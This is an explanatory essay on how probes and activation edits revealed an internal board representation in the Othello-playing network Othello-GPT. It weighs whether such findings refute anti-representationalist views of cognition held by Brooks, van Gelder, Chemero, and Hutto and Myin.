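# World models in sequence-prediction networks and the case against anti-representationalism

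## What are sequence-prediction networks, and how are their internal states read?

A sequence-prediction network is an artificial neural network trained on the single task of predicting the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The items can be words, as in the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or moves in a board game. Since the early 2020s, researchers have examined the internal states of such networks and recovered information that the networks were not trained to produce, including the arrangement of pieces on a game board, the location of a city and the date of an event. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists see these findings as a challenge to anti-representationalism, the family of views on which science can explain much or all of cognition without internal representations. They reason that if a network whose only input is lists of moves develops something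 like an internal board, then skilled performance in general may depend on inner models of the world. The strength of this argument depends on what the experiments measure.

### The network and its training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. An algorithm adjusts them slightly, example after example, so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing at its task. For a language model, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the task is to estimate the probability of each possible next token from the tokens before it:

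$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$

A token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or a piece of a word.

Board games make the same set-up easier to study, because anyone can work out the true state of the game. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then flip. The network, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of sixty tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares are filled at the start. A game is a list of these tokens. A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58, and the input does not indicate that C4 is next to B4, or that the tokens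 stand for squares at all. It also omits whose turn it was and which discs flipped.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. Each token first becomes a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, which is random at the outset and changes with training. The vectors then pass through eight layers, and each layer does two things. Attention mixes into the vector at each position a weighted combination of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the context. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so every position carries a running total through the network, known as the residual stream. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, one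 layer computes

$x^{mid} = x^{l} + \sum_h Att_h(x^{l})$, and then $x^{l+1} = x^{mid} + MLP(x^{mid})$,

where $h$ runs over the layer's eight attention heads, the units that do the mixing in parallel. Attention reaches only backwards, so the vector for move 20 can draw on moves 1 to 20 and on nothing later. After the last layer a final step turns the vector at the latest position into sixty scores, one per token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

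An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in the sequence. After twenty moves, Othello-GPT's eight layers have produced 160 activations, each 512 numbers long. If the network represents the board, that representation is somewhere in these activations.

The loss for a game is the cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the moves that in fact followed:

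$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(m_t \mid m_1, \dots, m_{t-1})$

Here $m_t$ is the next move in the transcript. The prediction adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave that move a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave the move a probability of one in a hundred. Every symbol in the formula stands for a move or a probability, so it has no term for a board, the colour of a disc or the rules. It also doesn't distinguish legal from illegal moves, since probability given to a legal move that did not come next raises the loss exactly as much as the same probability given to an illegal one.

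The larger of the two training sets holds 20 million computer-generated games whose moves are random apart from being legal, so over the long run a network minimizes its loss by spreading its probability over the legal moves and giving none to the rest. Which moves are legal depends on where the discs lie. A network could predict them by keeping track of the board or by using many shortcuts that happen to correlate with legality, and the loss depends only on the predictions. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict tokens therefore does nothing else. Inferring from good predictions that the network has an inner board is no safer. Othello-GPT almost always chooses legal moves, but the training formula does not determine how it does so.

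### Probes

A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to catalogue the linguistic information in language networks, such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

The experimenter freezes the trained network, runs it on a large number of games and stores the activation at some chosen layer after each move. An ordinary computer program replays the same games by the rules and records what each square holds at that moment. These records are the labels, and the network itself never receives them. The experimenter then fits a classifier that takes an activation and outputs a guess about a square. In a linear probe the classifier is

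$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$,

where $x$ is the activation and $W$ is a table of weights with one set of 512 numbers for each of the three things a square can hold: nothing, a disc of one side or a disc of the other. Multiplying each set into the activation and adding up gives three scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Only $W$ changes during the fitting. Geometrically, each set of weights picks out a direction in a space of 512 dimensions, and the probe measures how far the activation extends along it. For all 64 squares together the table holds 98,304 weights.

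The last step is to test the probe on games that were not used to fit it. Nanda and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each layer. They had 3.5 million games for training, though about 100,000 training samples were enough in practice. They used another 512 games to decide when to stop training and 1,000 more for the test.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. A probe that answers "empty" for every square is right about 53 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also fitted linear probes to a copy of Othello-GPT with random, untrained weights, and these got 71 to 73 per cent of the squares right, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. A score of 75 per cent would therefore show almost nothing about what the network had learned in training. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), adds that the score depends on the probe and its data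 as well as on the network.

That dependence is the reason for keeping probes simple. The list of moves completely determines the board, so a sufficiently elaborate classifier could work out the board from an activation that merely stored the moves, and its success would be due to its own computation. Researchers therefore mostly use linear probes or networks with two layers of weights. However, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up; in several languages, one nonlinear probe recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

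### Interventions

If the probe succeeds on the held-out games, the activations correlate reliably with the board. They carry information about it in the sense that smoke carries information about fire, an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). The probe's success does not show that the network uses this information. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond was using that information.

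In real networks, a probe can read information that has no effect on the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image-processing transformer to count black squares and bars on a grid, which it did without error. In the last layers, linear probes could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the activations at positions where an object lay. But replacing such an activation with its counterpart from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly at those positions, yet swapping in a single activation from a two-object image could change the answer for a one-object image from one to two. Huang and Chang tested one network on twenty pairs of images, so their results show that what a probe can read and what affects the answer can differ, but not how often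 they do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in a language model, where the components that best matched a true-or-false probe were often not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Selecting components by how active they were, as well as how well they matched the probe, changed the behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by match alone.

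Huang and Chang intervened on the activations, editing them in the middle of a run to see whether the output changed as predicted. The crudest kind of intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter disables some units and checks whether the network performs worse. This can show that a component matters without showing what it matters for. Huang and Chang's technique, activation patching, is more informative. The experimenter runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" while substituting one stored activation from the French run. If the answer switches from Berlin to Paris, that activation carried information the answer depended on.

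With a probe in hand, an experimenter can aim more precisely still, and edit what the activations indicate about one square. Li and colleagues did this by holding the probe fixed and nudging the activation until the probe's output matched an altered board $B'$:

$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \dfrac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$

This works like the fitting procedure, except that the weights now stay fixed and the activation changes, with step size $\alpha$. Nanda and colleagues only needed to add a vector, $x' \leftarrow x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the probe's direction for the desired contents of the square. Both teams edited several layers in succession, because later layers would otherwise pick up information about the unedited board.

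Altering one disc changes which moves are legal. If $N$ moves are legal on the altered board, the experimenter takes the network's $N$ most probable moves, counts the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included, and compares the total with the count for a run without the edit. Othello-GPT's predicted moves closely matched those legal on the altered board. This result counts as evidence mainly because the prediction is so specific. Almost any large edit will change a network's output, but random damage is very unlikely to produce just the set of moves that would be legal if one particular disc were the other colour.

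### Two senses of "world model"

Many researchers describe such a result by saying the network has a world model. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and, before acting, use it to "try out various alternatives" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). The term has since spread to robots, video generators and much else. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is.

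In the minimal sense, a world model is an internal structure that mirrors the states of some domain and affects the system's behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the mirroring part a precise form. Let $\alpha$ be the process that turns the world into input (here, writing down the moves of a game), $f_1$ the part of the network that turns input into activations, and $g$ a simple function such as a linear probe. Let $\varphi$ be the function that takes the world straight to a simplified description of it (here, looking at the game and noting the board). The activations contain a world model if

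$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$,

that is, if the route through the network arrives at the same description as the direct route. In practice an approximate match has to do.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read the description from the raw input, and as emergent only if none could read it from the output. It is causal if its state predicts some varying aspect of the network's behaviour, and interventions test this. Good performance alone is not enough, because a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up move sequences in a table. The three authors see little point in crediting such a program with a model of the game.

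Their definition deliberately leaves out any ability to work out what would happen if someone acted. The stronger sense of "world model" makes that ability central, as Craik did. In this sense, the system can run the model detached from current input to simulate possible futures and compare them. This is the usual meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards for their actions. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces it from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 proposal of a learned simulator for planning, through Dreamer, which learned how to act entirely within imagined sequences, to MuZero, which searched a tree of possible moves using a learned model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates the model from the planner, which queries it about, for example, what follows one action, what follows a series of them, or what would have followed had something been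 different.

A network can satisfy the minimal definition without having this capacity. An internal board that feeds directly into the choice of the next move represents only the current position, and Millière and Buckner find no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board to simulate sequences of future moves. Probes and single-square edits would not reveal such a capacity anyway, because they concern only the current position.

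### Vehicle, content and correctness

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate pattern of activation a "representation". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) contrasts this loose use of the word with philosophers' narrower one. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the physical or computational state that represents something, from its content, what the state represents as true. On a paper map, the vehicle is ink, and the content might be that the river runs south of the town. In Othello-GPT, the vehicle would be a pattern in the 512 numbers, and the content might be that E6 holds a white disc.

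A state with content can be wrong. For example, a state that represents the disc on E6 as white is incorrect if the disc is black. Correlation alone does not make error possible. Suppose that flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, its content is "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. Millière and Buckner therefore distinguish the information condition, which probes test, and the use condition, which interventions test, from the requirement that there be something the state is supposed to indicate. Many theories base this standard on a history of selection, such as evolution or learning. In a probing experiment, the standard comes from the labels, which the experimenter supplies.

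## What do anti-representationalists deny, and what would refute them?

Some anti-representationalists deny that an agent needs a central model of its surroundings. Others deny that scientists need to mention representations to explain its behavior, and still others deny that its inner states have content. Hardly any deny that the agent has internal structure, which is what a probe finds.

In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin, himself an anti-representationalist, distinguishes the claim that cognition involves no representations from the claim that our best explanations of cognition don't mention any. A discovery could refute just one of these. If some brain state turned out to represent the weather but made no difference to behaviour, the first claim would be false and the second unaffected. Facchin also limits the dispute to the content-bearing states that cognitive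 scientists posit below the level of introspection. He knows of no anti-representationalist who denies that stop signs and paintings represent things.

### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued against internal representations on engineering grounds in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Mobile robots had typically used their sensors to build an internal description of the room, then used it to plan a route before moving. Brooks built his robots in layers that each linked sensing directly to action. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from bumping into things, the next sent it in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third made it head for distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no layer kept a map for the others to use. The robot sensed a wall again whenever its location mattered, an approach Brooks summed up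 in the slogan that the world is its own best model.

These robots did have internal states, such as timers and stored sensor readings. Brooks denied only the need for a central model through which all behaviour has to pass. It would count against him if navigation in a cluttered room failed without a stored map, or if layered robots stopped improving at a point where robots with maps kept improving. Othello-GPT is weak evidence either way because it receives only a list of moves and has no board to look at, so it could not use Brooks's alternative to an inner model.

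### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder chose an older machine, James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed while its load and steam pressure vary. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage connected to them partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

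In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computational governor. That device would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure it needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it, adjust the valve, and start again. Watt's governor goes through no such steps. Van Gelder described its arms with an equation:

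$\dfrac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \dfrac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\dfrac{d\theta}{dt}$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, $\omega$ the speed of the engine, $n$ a gearing constant, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ the friction at the hinges. The first term throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their motion. A further equation makes the change in engine speed depend on the valve, and so on $\theta$. Once the engine is running steadily with the arms raised, both derivatives are zero and

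$\cos\theta = \dfrac{g}{l\,n^2\omega^2}$,

which gives every speed its own angle. Anyone who knew the constants could then read the speed off the arms. While the speed is changing, though, the arms lag behind it.

Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the flywheel. Three years later, Bechtel answered each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Van Gelder's first reason was that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the notion adds nothing to them. Bechtel replied that an explanation need not use the word, but it has to convey that the angle registers the speed and that the valve linkage uses it. Watt added the arms because the speed of a flywheel cannot open a valve by itself. Van Gelder also argued that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but he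 thought that representation also requires a user of the information, and that the valve linkage was one.

Van Gelder then questioned whether there was a proper correlation, given the lag. Bechtel thought a representation could be late or wrong and still be a representation. He borrowed the philosopher Ruth Millikan's point that a radiation alarm would still represent leaks even if it had only ever gone off by mistake. Van Gelder put most weight on his last reason, that angle and speed determine each other at every moment and that this relationship is too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel saw no reason why a state could not stand in for something and also help change it.

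Bechtel's answers on correlation and lag are convincing. The two men's disagreement about explanatory work is a disagreement about what an explanation has to provide. The equations predict everything the arms and the engine do without treating the angle as a stand-in, but they leave out what the arms are for.

Van Gelder denied that explanations need representations, and denied that the governor had any, but he did not object to internal structure. In a joint essay of the same year, he and Robert Port allowed "plenty of room for representation" in dynamical models, so long as the rules of the system apply to numerical states and not to representations as such. To refute him, one would have to find skilled behaviour that nobody could understand without treating some inner state as a stand-in for something else. His favourite reason, that the governor's arms and the engine determine each other,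 doesn't carry over to Othello-GPT. When the network reads the transcript of a finished game, the moves fix the board and nothing in the activations can alter it.

### Absent and abstract targets

Brooks's robots and Watt's governor respond only to things that are present and acting on them. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected in 1994 that such cases support no general conclusion. As Facchin reconstructs their challenge, some problems are "representation-hungry" because they concern something absent or abstract. An absent target, such as tomorrow morning's coffee, sends the agent no signal it could rely on. An abstract target, such as the Pope's belongings, does send signals, but they are too varied or unruly to guide behaviour directly. A ring and a robe, for instance, look nothing alike. Clark and Toribio's own example was macaques that avoid fights with monkeys they have earlier seen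 grooming a high-ranking female. The grooming still affects what the macaques do after it is over, and stored knowledge is the obvious explanation.

They argued only that nobody had produced an explanation without representations, not that one was impossible. Facchin thinks the challenge rests on the false assumption that the information needed for such tasks is generally unavailable in the environment.

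Playing Othello from a list of moves is a representation-hungry task of the abstract kind, because no single token in the list shows that E6 holds a white disc. Clark and Toribio expected "some inner item or pattern" to stand for the abstract property in such cases, and the decoded board state looks like one. Facchin could point out that the network has the whole list available at every step, but determining what is on E6 from that list takes a good deal of processing.

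### Explaining without representations

The philosopher Anthony Chemero includes the explanatory claim in his definition of radical embodied cognitive science, the approach he defends in his 2009 book. It studies perception, cognition and action as embodied, "using explanatory tools that do not posit mental representations". The blog post *Chemero (2009), Chapter 2* (2011) quotes the definition and discusses the surrounding argument. Chemero's tools are equations of the kind that describe the governor, and he concedes that a representationalist can use them too. To show that they can handle representation-hungry tasks, he cites an experiment by van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2002), in which people imagined reaching for a target with a rod. A simple dynamical model correctly predicted the general pattern of their behaviour.

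Chemero is unusually explicit about the notion of representation he opposes, which he takes from Millikan. According to the definition quoted in *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a representation

- stands between a producer and a consumer that have become fitted to each other,
- has the function of adapting the consumer to some aspect of the environment, even when that aspect is not the case, and
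- belongs to a family of states whose variations correspond to variations in the environment.

He could have made his case more easily by adopting a stricter definition of representation, such as Brian Cantwell Smith's, on which a state represents something only if it can survive the complete loss of causal contact with it. A frog that tracks a fly only while the fly is in view would then not represent the fly, and many of the cases that psychologists call representations would no longer count.

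Othello-GPT does fairly well on Chemero's list. Training has fitted the later layers to the earlier ones, and after one square of the internal board state is edited, the later layers favour moves that fit the edited board rather than the actual one. It is unclear whether the internal board state has a function, and whether a game that exists only as a transcript counts as an environment.

Even a clear instance of such a state would not refute Chemero's explanatory claim if scientists could explain the behaviour equally well without mentioning it. The claim would be refuted if models with representations predicted a body of animal or human behaviour that models without them persistently failed to predict.

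### Minds without content

Enactivists explain the mind through an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's radical enactivism, set out in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), adds that basic minds, those without language and culture, work without content. Hutto and Myin still accept that inner structure exists and affects behaviour.

Their main argument is what they call the Hard Problem of Content, which is to explain in scientific terms how a state could be true or false. Covariation alone can't explain this because it leaves no room for error. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their argument is that anyone who relies on information faces a dilemma. Either information is only covariation, and so isn't content, or it includes something more, a basic property of nature that nobody has explained.

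Hutto and Myin also don't think that evolution can supply what is missing. Suppose natural selection has given a frog an inner state that makes it snap at flies. Selection favoured frogs that got fed, and would have favoured them equally whether the state meant "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". In their view, biology can explain why the frog's behaviour is directed at flies, but not whether the frog takes them as flies, as food or as small dark moving things.

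They make an exception for people who have grown up with a public language, who they say do have contentful thoughts. Their second book, *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), explains perceiving, imagining and remembering through the interaction between contentless and contentful cognition. Facchin lists them among those who eliminate representations everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with this exception.

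Refuting this position would take an account of how states can be true or false without relying on language or social norms, and evidence that basic minds have such states. Finding more decodable structure would not refute it, because Hutto and Myin never denied that the structure exists. The reviewer suggests a less direct objection, that if perception attributes no properties to things, it becomes hard to say what distinguishes an illusion from seeing correctly. The reviewer thinks this leaves Hutto and Myin unable to allow that creatures with basic minds undergo illusions. If that follows, an animal fooled by a visual illusion is evidence against them. They could answer that the animal responds inappropriately without representing anything falsely.

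### The argument from networks

The argument from sequence-prediction networks to the falsity of anti-representationalism needs four premises:

1. Networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence acquire internal states that correspond to the domain the sequences come from.
2. The networks use those states to make their predictions.
3. Internal states that a system uses in this way are representations with content.
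4. According to anti-representationalism, performance of this kind needs no representations with content.

Probes provide evidence about the first premise, and interventions provide evidence about the second. The third premise is philosophical, and the fourth is a claim about what certain philosophers hold.

Watt's governor is a good test of the third premise because it satisfies the first two. The angle of its arms corresponds to the speed of the engine, and the valve uses that angle. If someone lifts the arms by hand, the valve closes as it would if the engine were racing. If correspondence and use are enough for content, the governor has contentful states, and van Gelder can be refuted without evidence from trained networks. Bechtel would accept something close to that. Anyone who thinks content requires more has to name a further condition and show that Othello-GPT meets it. The obvious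 candidate is the richness of the correspondence, since the arms track one quantity and the network tracks 64 squares. Hutto and Myin would reject the third premise however rich the correspondence was.

The argument also has a gap around the word "needs". If Othello-GPT plays by means of representations, it doesn't follow that every system must. To close the gap, the fourth premise would have to attribute to anti-representationalists the claim that such performance never *involves* contentful states. That fits the existence claim in Facchin's distinction, but it doesn't address Chemero's definition, which concerns explanatory tools. Against Chemero, the argument has to show that the best explanation of the performance mentions content, and that this also holds for organisms. He has already declined to take the second step. *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*,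 his 2023 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, separates the technological question of whether computers can be intelligent from the scientific question of how humans and other animals are intelligent.

### Surface statistics are a different target

The Othello researchers were mostly arguing against the view that sequence-prediction networks merely memorize surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which, rather than against anti-representationalism. Li and colleagues asked whether networks do this or rely on internal representations of the process that generates the sequences. Evidence for the first two premises bears directly on that question, because a network that has a board state and uses it has learned more than which tokens tend to occur together.

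Anti-representationalism is independent of the view that language models lack world models, so refuting that view does not refute anti-representationalism. Many critics of language models believe that people carry rich models of the world in their heads and that language models have none. An enactivist can accept every result about Othello-GPT and still hold that animals manage without representational content.

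Most criticisms of language models from enactivists and their allies concern bodies and social life. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), Chemero grants that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense. But he argues that language models don't know what their sentences mean, and he attributes the difference from human cognition to their lack of a body. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Birhane and McGann reject two assumptions behind the grander claims about language models: that a language is a distinct and complete thing a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. Finding a representation of a game board inside a network doesn't address either criticism.

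Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues therefore draw conclusions about networks in their Othello papers and do not discuss enactivism. Goldstein and Levinstein go further and argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. That amounts to a defence of the third premise, but they ask whether ChatGPT has a mind and do not discuss animal minds.

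### Korbak's argument against radical enactivism

One philosopher did use neural networks to argue against anti-representationalism, three years before the Othello work. In *Unsupervised Learning and the Natural Origins of Content*, Korbak (2019) responds to Hutto and Myin's criticism of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Hutto and Myin argued that the theory leads to "bootstrap hell", because a brain must already have contents in order to predict what is out there, but has nowhere to get them if all it ever receives is contentless stimulation.

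Korbak's first reply is that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data that nobody has labelled, can arrive at contentful representations. He draws on the language models of the time and on Brian Skyrms's signalling games. In the simplest such game a sender sees one of two equally likely states, say rain or sun, and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts, and both players are rewarded if the act suits the weather. At first the signals mean nothing. As rewards strengthen whatever worked, each signal usually becomes tied to one state. Skyrms measures the information a signal carries about a state as

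$\log_2 \dfrac{P(\text{state} \mid \text{signal})}{P(\text{state})}$,

so a signal that raises the probability of rain from one half to one carries one bit. Nobody put the meaning in at the start.

Hutto and Myin can answer that a change in probability is still covariation. Korbak's second reply doesn't depend on that dispute. Hutto and Myin themselves hold that content arose from contentless beginnings, once creatures developed the right social and linguistic practices. Korbak argues that this account assumes a bootstrapping equivalent to the one they rule out for the brain. The reviewer of their first book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews made a related complaint that they set a very high standard for naturalistic theories of content but gave few details of how language meets it. Korbak's second reply is stronger than his first, but it shows at most that Hutto and Myin have more to explain,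 and it leaves open whether basic minds have content.

Language models are also an awkward example for his first reply. Their training text comes from people who already have a language, so an enactivist can say that any content in the network is borrowed from the practices that produced the text. The content also may not be about the world. In *Teleosemantics for Neural Word Embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's theory to the word vectors that one algorithm learns. He concludes that they do have descriptive content, but that they describe the contexts in which words appear.

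Othello-GPT suits Korbak's purpose better on both counts. Its training games were generated at random, so they don't reflect any player's thoughts, although people invented the rules. There is also a definite board that its inner states could represent.

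## What was found inside the Othello network?

The first two premises of the argument from networks, about correspondence and use, rest on Othello-GPT more than on any other system. Li and colleagues trained two main versions, each with about 25 million adjustable weights. One learned from the 20 million random legal games, and the other from roughly 112,000 championship games played by human experts trying to win.

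### Legal moves without memorized games

Li and colleagues gave each network the beginnings of games it had not met in training and checked whether the move to which it gave the highest probability was legal. An untrained copy with random weights chose an illegal move 93.29 per cent of the time. The network trained on championship games did so 5.17 per cent of the time, and the network trained on random games 0.01 per cent of the time.

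A network could in principle score this well by storing transcripts. To test for that, Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves (C5, D6, E3 or F4 in their labelling), and they generated 20 million new training games, none of which opened with C5. The network trained on these games still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences missing from its training data. Some of the test boards may have come up in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves, so memorized transcripts would not have helped it recognize a familiar board reached by a new sequence.

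The test rules out memorization of games, but the network could still have learned shortcuts that work equally well after any opening. Li and colleagues therefore looked inside the network.

### Reading the board

They fitted linear probes at each layer, and also probes with two layers of weights:

$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$,

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. That small step lets the probe respond to combinations, such as one feature being present only when another is absent. The table gives the lowest error that each kind of probe reached at any layer, next to the rate of illegal moves.

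| Network | Illegal first choices (%) | Linear probe error (%) | Two-layer probe error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 5.17 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random legal games | 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The two-layer probes did far better on the trained networks, and their extra layer alone doesn't explain the improvement. If that layer had been computing the board itself from a record of the moves, it should have helped on the untrained network too, but there it cut the error by little more than one percentage point.

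In the network trained on random games, the two-layer probe's error fell from 11.3 per cent after the first layer to 1.7 per cent after the seventh, so the network seems to build its representation of the board gradually. Li and colleagues also plotted the weights the probes learned for each square. For the trained networks, the weights for neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, roughly in the shape of the board, although the input does not specify which squares are neighbours. The weights for the untrained network formed a more jumbled grid.

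Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way, but within a year that conclusion turned out to depend on how they had labelled the discs.

### Editing one square

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues prepared 2,000 cases for their edits, each consisting of a partial game, one square and a new colour for the disc on that square. The edited board could arise in a legal game in only half of the cases.

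A short game shows what such an edit should do. In ordinary Othello notation, the game starts with White on d4 and e5 and Black on d5 and e4. (Li and colleagues use the mirror image of this layout, which makes no difference here.) Black opens with d3, which traps the white disc on d4 and turns it black. White now has a single disc, on e5, and can play c3, c5 or e3. Suppose an experimenter edits the activations so that the probe reads d5 as white instead of black. White's legal moves on the edited board are c3, d2, e3 and f3.

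| White's move | Discs it traps on the real board | Discs it traps on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| c3 | d4 | d4 |
| c5 | d5 | none (illegal) |
| d2 | none (illegal) | d3 and d4 |
| e3 | e4 | e4 |
| f3 | none (illegal) | e4 |

One move is no longer legal because there is no black disc on d5 to trap. Two others, d2 and f3, become legal because the white disc now on d5 can be the far end of a line, even though d2 is three squares away from it. If the edit had no effect, the network's four most probable moves would be c3, c5, e3 and some other square. Unless that square was d2 or f3, there would be four errors, with two legal moves missed and two illegal ones included.

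No legal game can produce this edited board, which has three black discs and two white. A board has five discs only after the first move. Black makes that move, and it always turns one white disc black, leaving four black discs and one white.

Edits that produce impossible boards avoid an objection to edits in general. An edit may merely return the activations to a state from some training game, so that the network produces the moves that usually followed in that game, without using the board. An impossible board has never occurred in any game, so there is no such state to return to. To get the moves right, the network has to combine the altered square with the unaltered ones. It may still do so piecemeal, since each separate line of discs on an impossible board is of a kind that often occurs in real games.

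Without an edit, the network's predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the target board by an average of 2.68 errors for the reachable boards and 2.59 for the unreachable ones. After the edits, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06. Errors come in pairs because the list of predicted moves is as long as the list of legal moves, so each illegal move on it displaces a legal one. The predictions were therefore perfect in at least 94 per cent of cases for the reachable boards and at least 97 per cent for the unreachable ones.

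The edits worked only at certain depths. Li and colleagues changed only the activations at the latest move, and got their best results by starting in the middle of the network and repeating the edit at every later layer. In one example they detail, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour, and only repeated edits made the new one stay. Starting too early disrupted layers that had not yet computed the board state. When the team edited only the deepest layers, the probe read the new board, but the predicted moves still fit the old one. This is what one would expect if the network computes moves from the board state in its later layers and needs a few of them to do it.

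Li and colleagues also used edits to map which squares a prediction depends on, changing the squares one at a time and recording how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense, since expert players consider the whole board when choosing a move.

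### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues changed the labels used to probe the network trained on random games. They replaced black, white and empty with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move, "yours" for the opponent's discs, and empty. With the old labels, their linear probes classified about 75 per cent of the squares correctly. With the new ones, accuracy rose from 90.9 per cent at the first layer to 99.6 per cent at the seventh, slightly better than the best two-layer probe's accuracy with the old labels.

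The two sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. A linear probe can't. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. A disc is "mine" when the product

$m = c\,t$

is $+1$, and "yours" when it is $-1$. Suppose the network stores $m$ along some direction in its activations. To recover the colour, a probe has to compute $c = m\,t$, which means multiplying two quantities that both vary, and a weighted sum can only add them.

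When a black disc stays put for ten moves, its value along the network's direction alternates $+1, -1, +1, -1$ as the turn passes between players, while a white disc's value alternates $-1, +1, -1, +1$. Over the whole game the two have the same average, so a probe trained to detect a fixed signal for black finds none. It can still tell occupied squares from empty ones. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of those and chose each disc's colour at random would score about 76.5 per cent (53 plus half of 47). The linear probes in both studies scored between 75 and 80 per cent. A two-layer probe can do the multiplication itself, which is probably why Li and colleagues needed one.

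The player-relative code also suits the task. If discs are labelled mine and yours, one rule for legal moves covers both players, whereas labelling them black and white requires two rules and a check on whose turn it is. The network applies the same weights at every move, so the player-relative code saves it from learning separate rules for Black and White. Nanda and colleagues also found traces of this code in the attention heads, some of which attended only to every other move, either those of the player about to move or those of the opponent.

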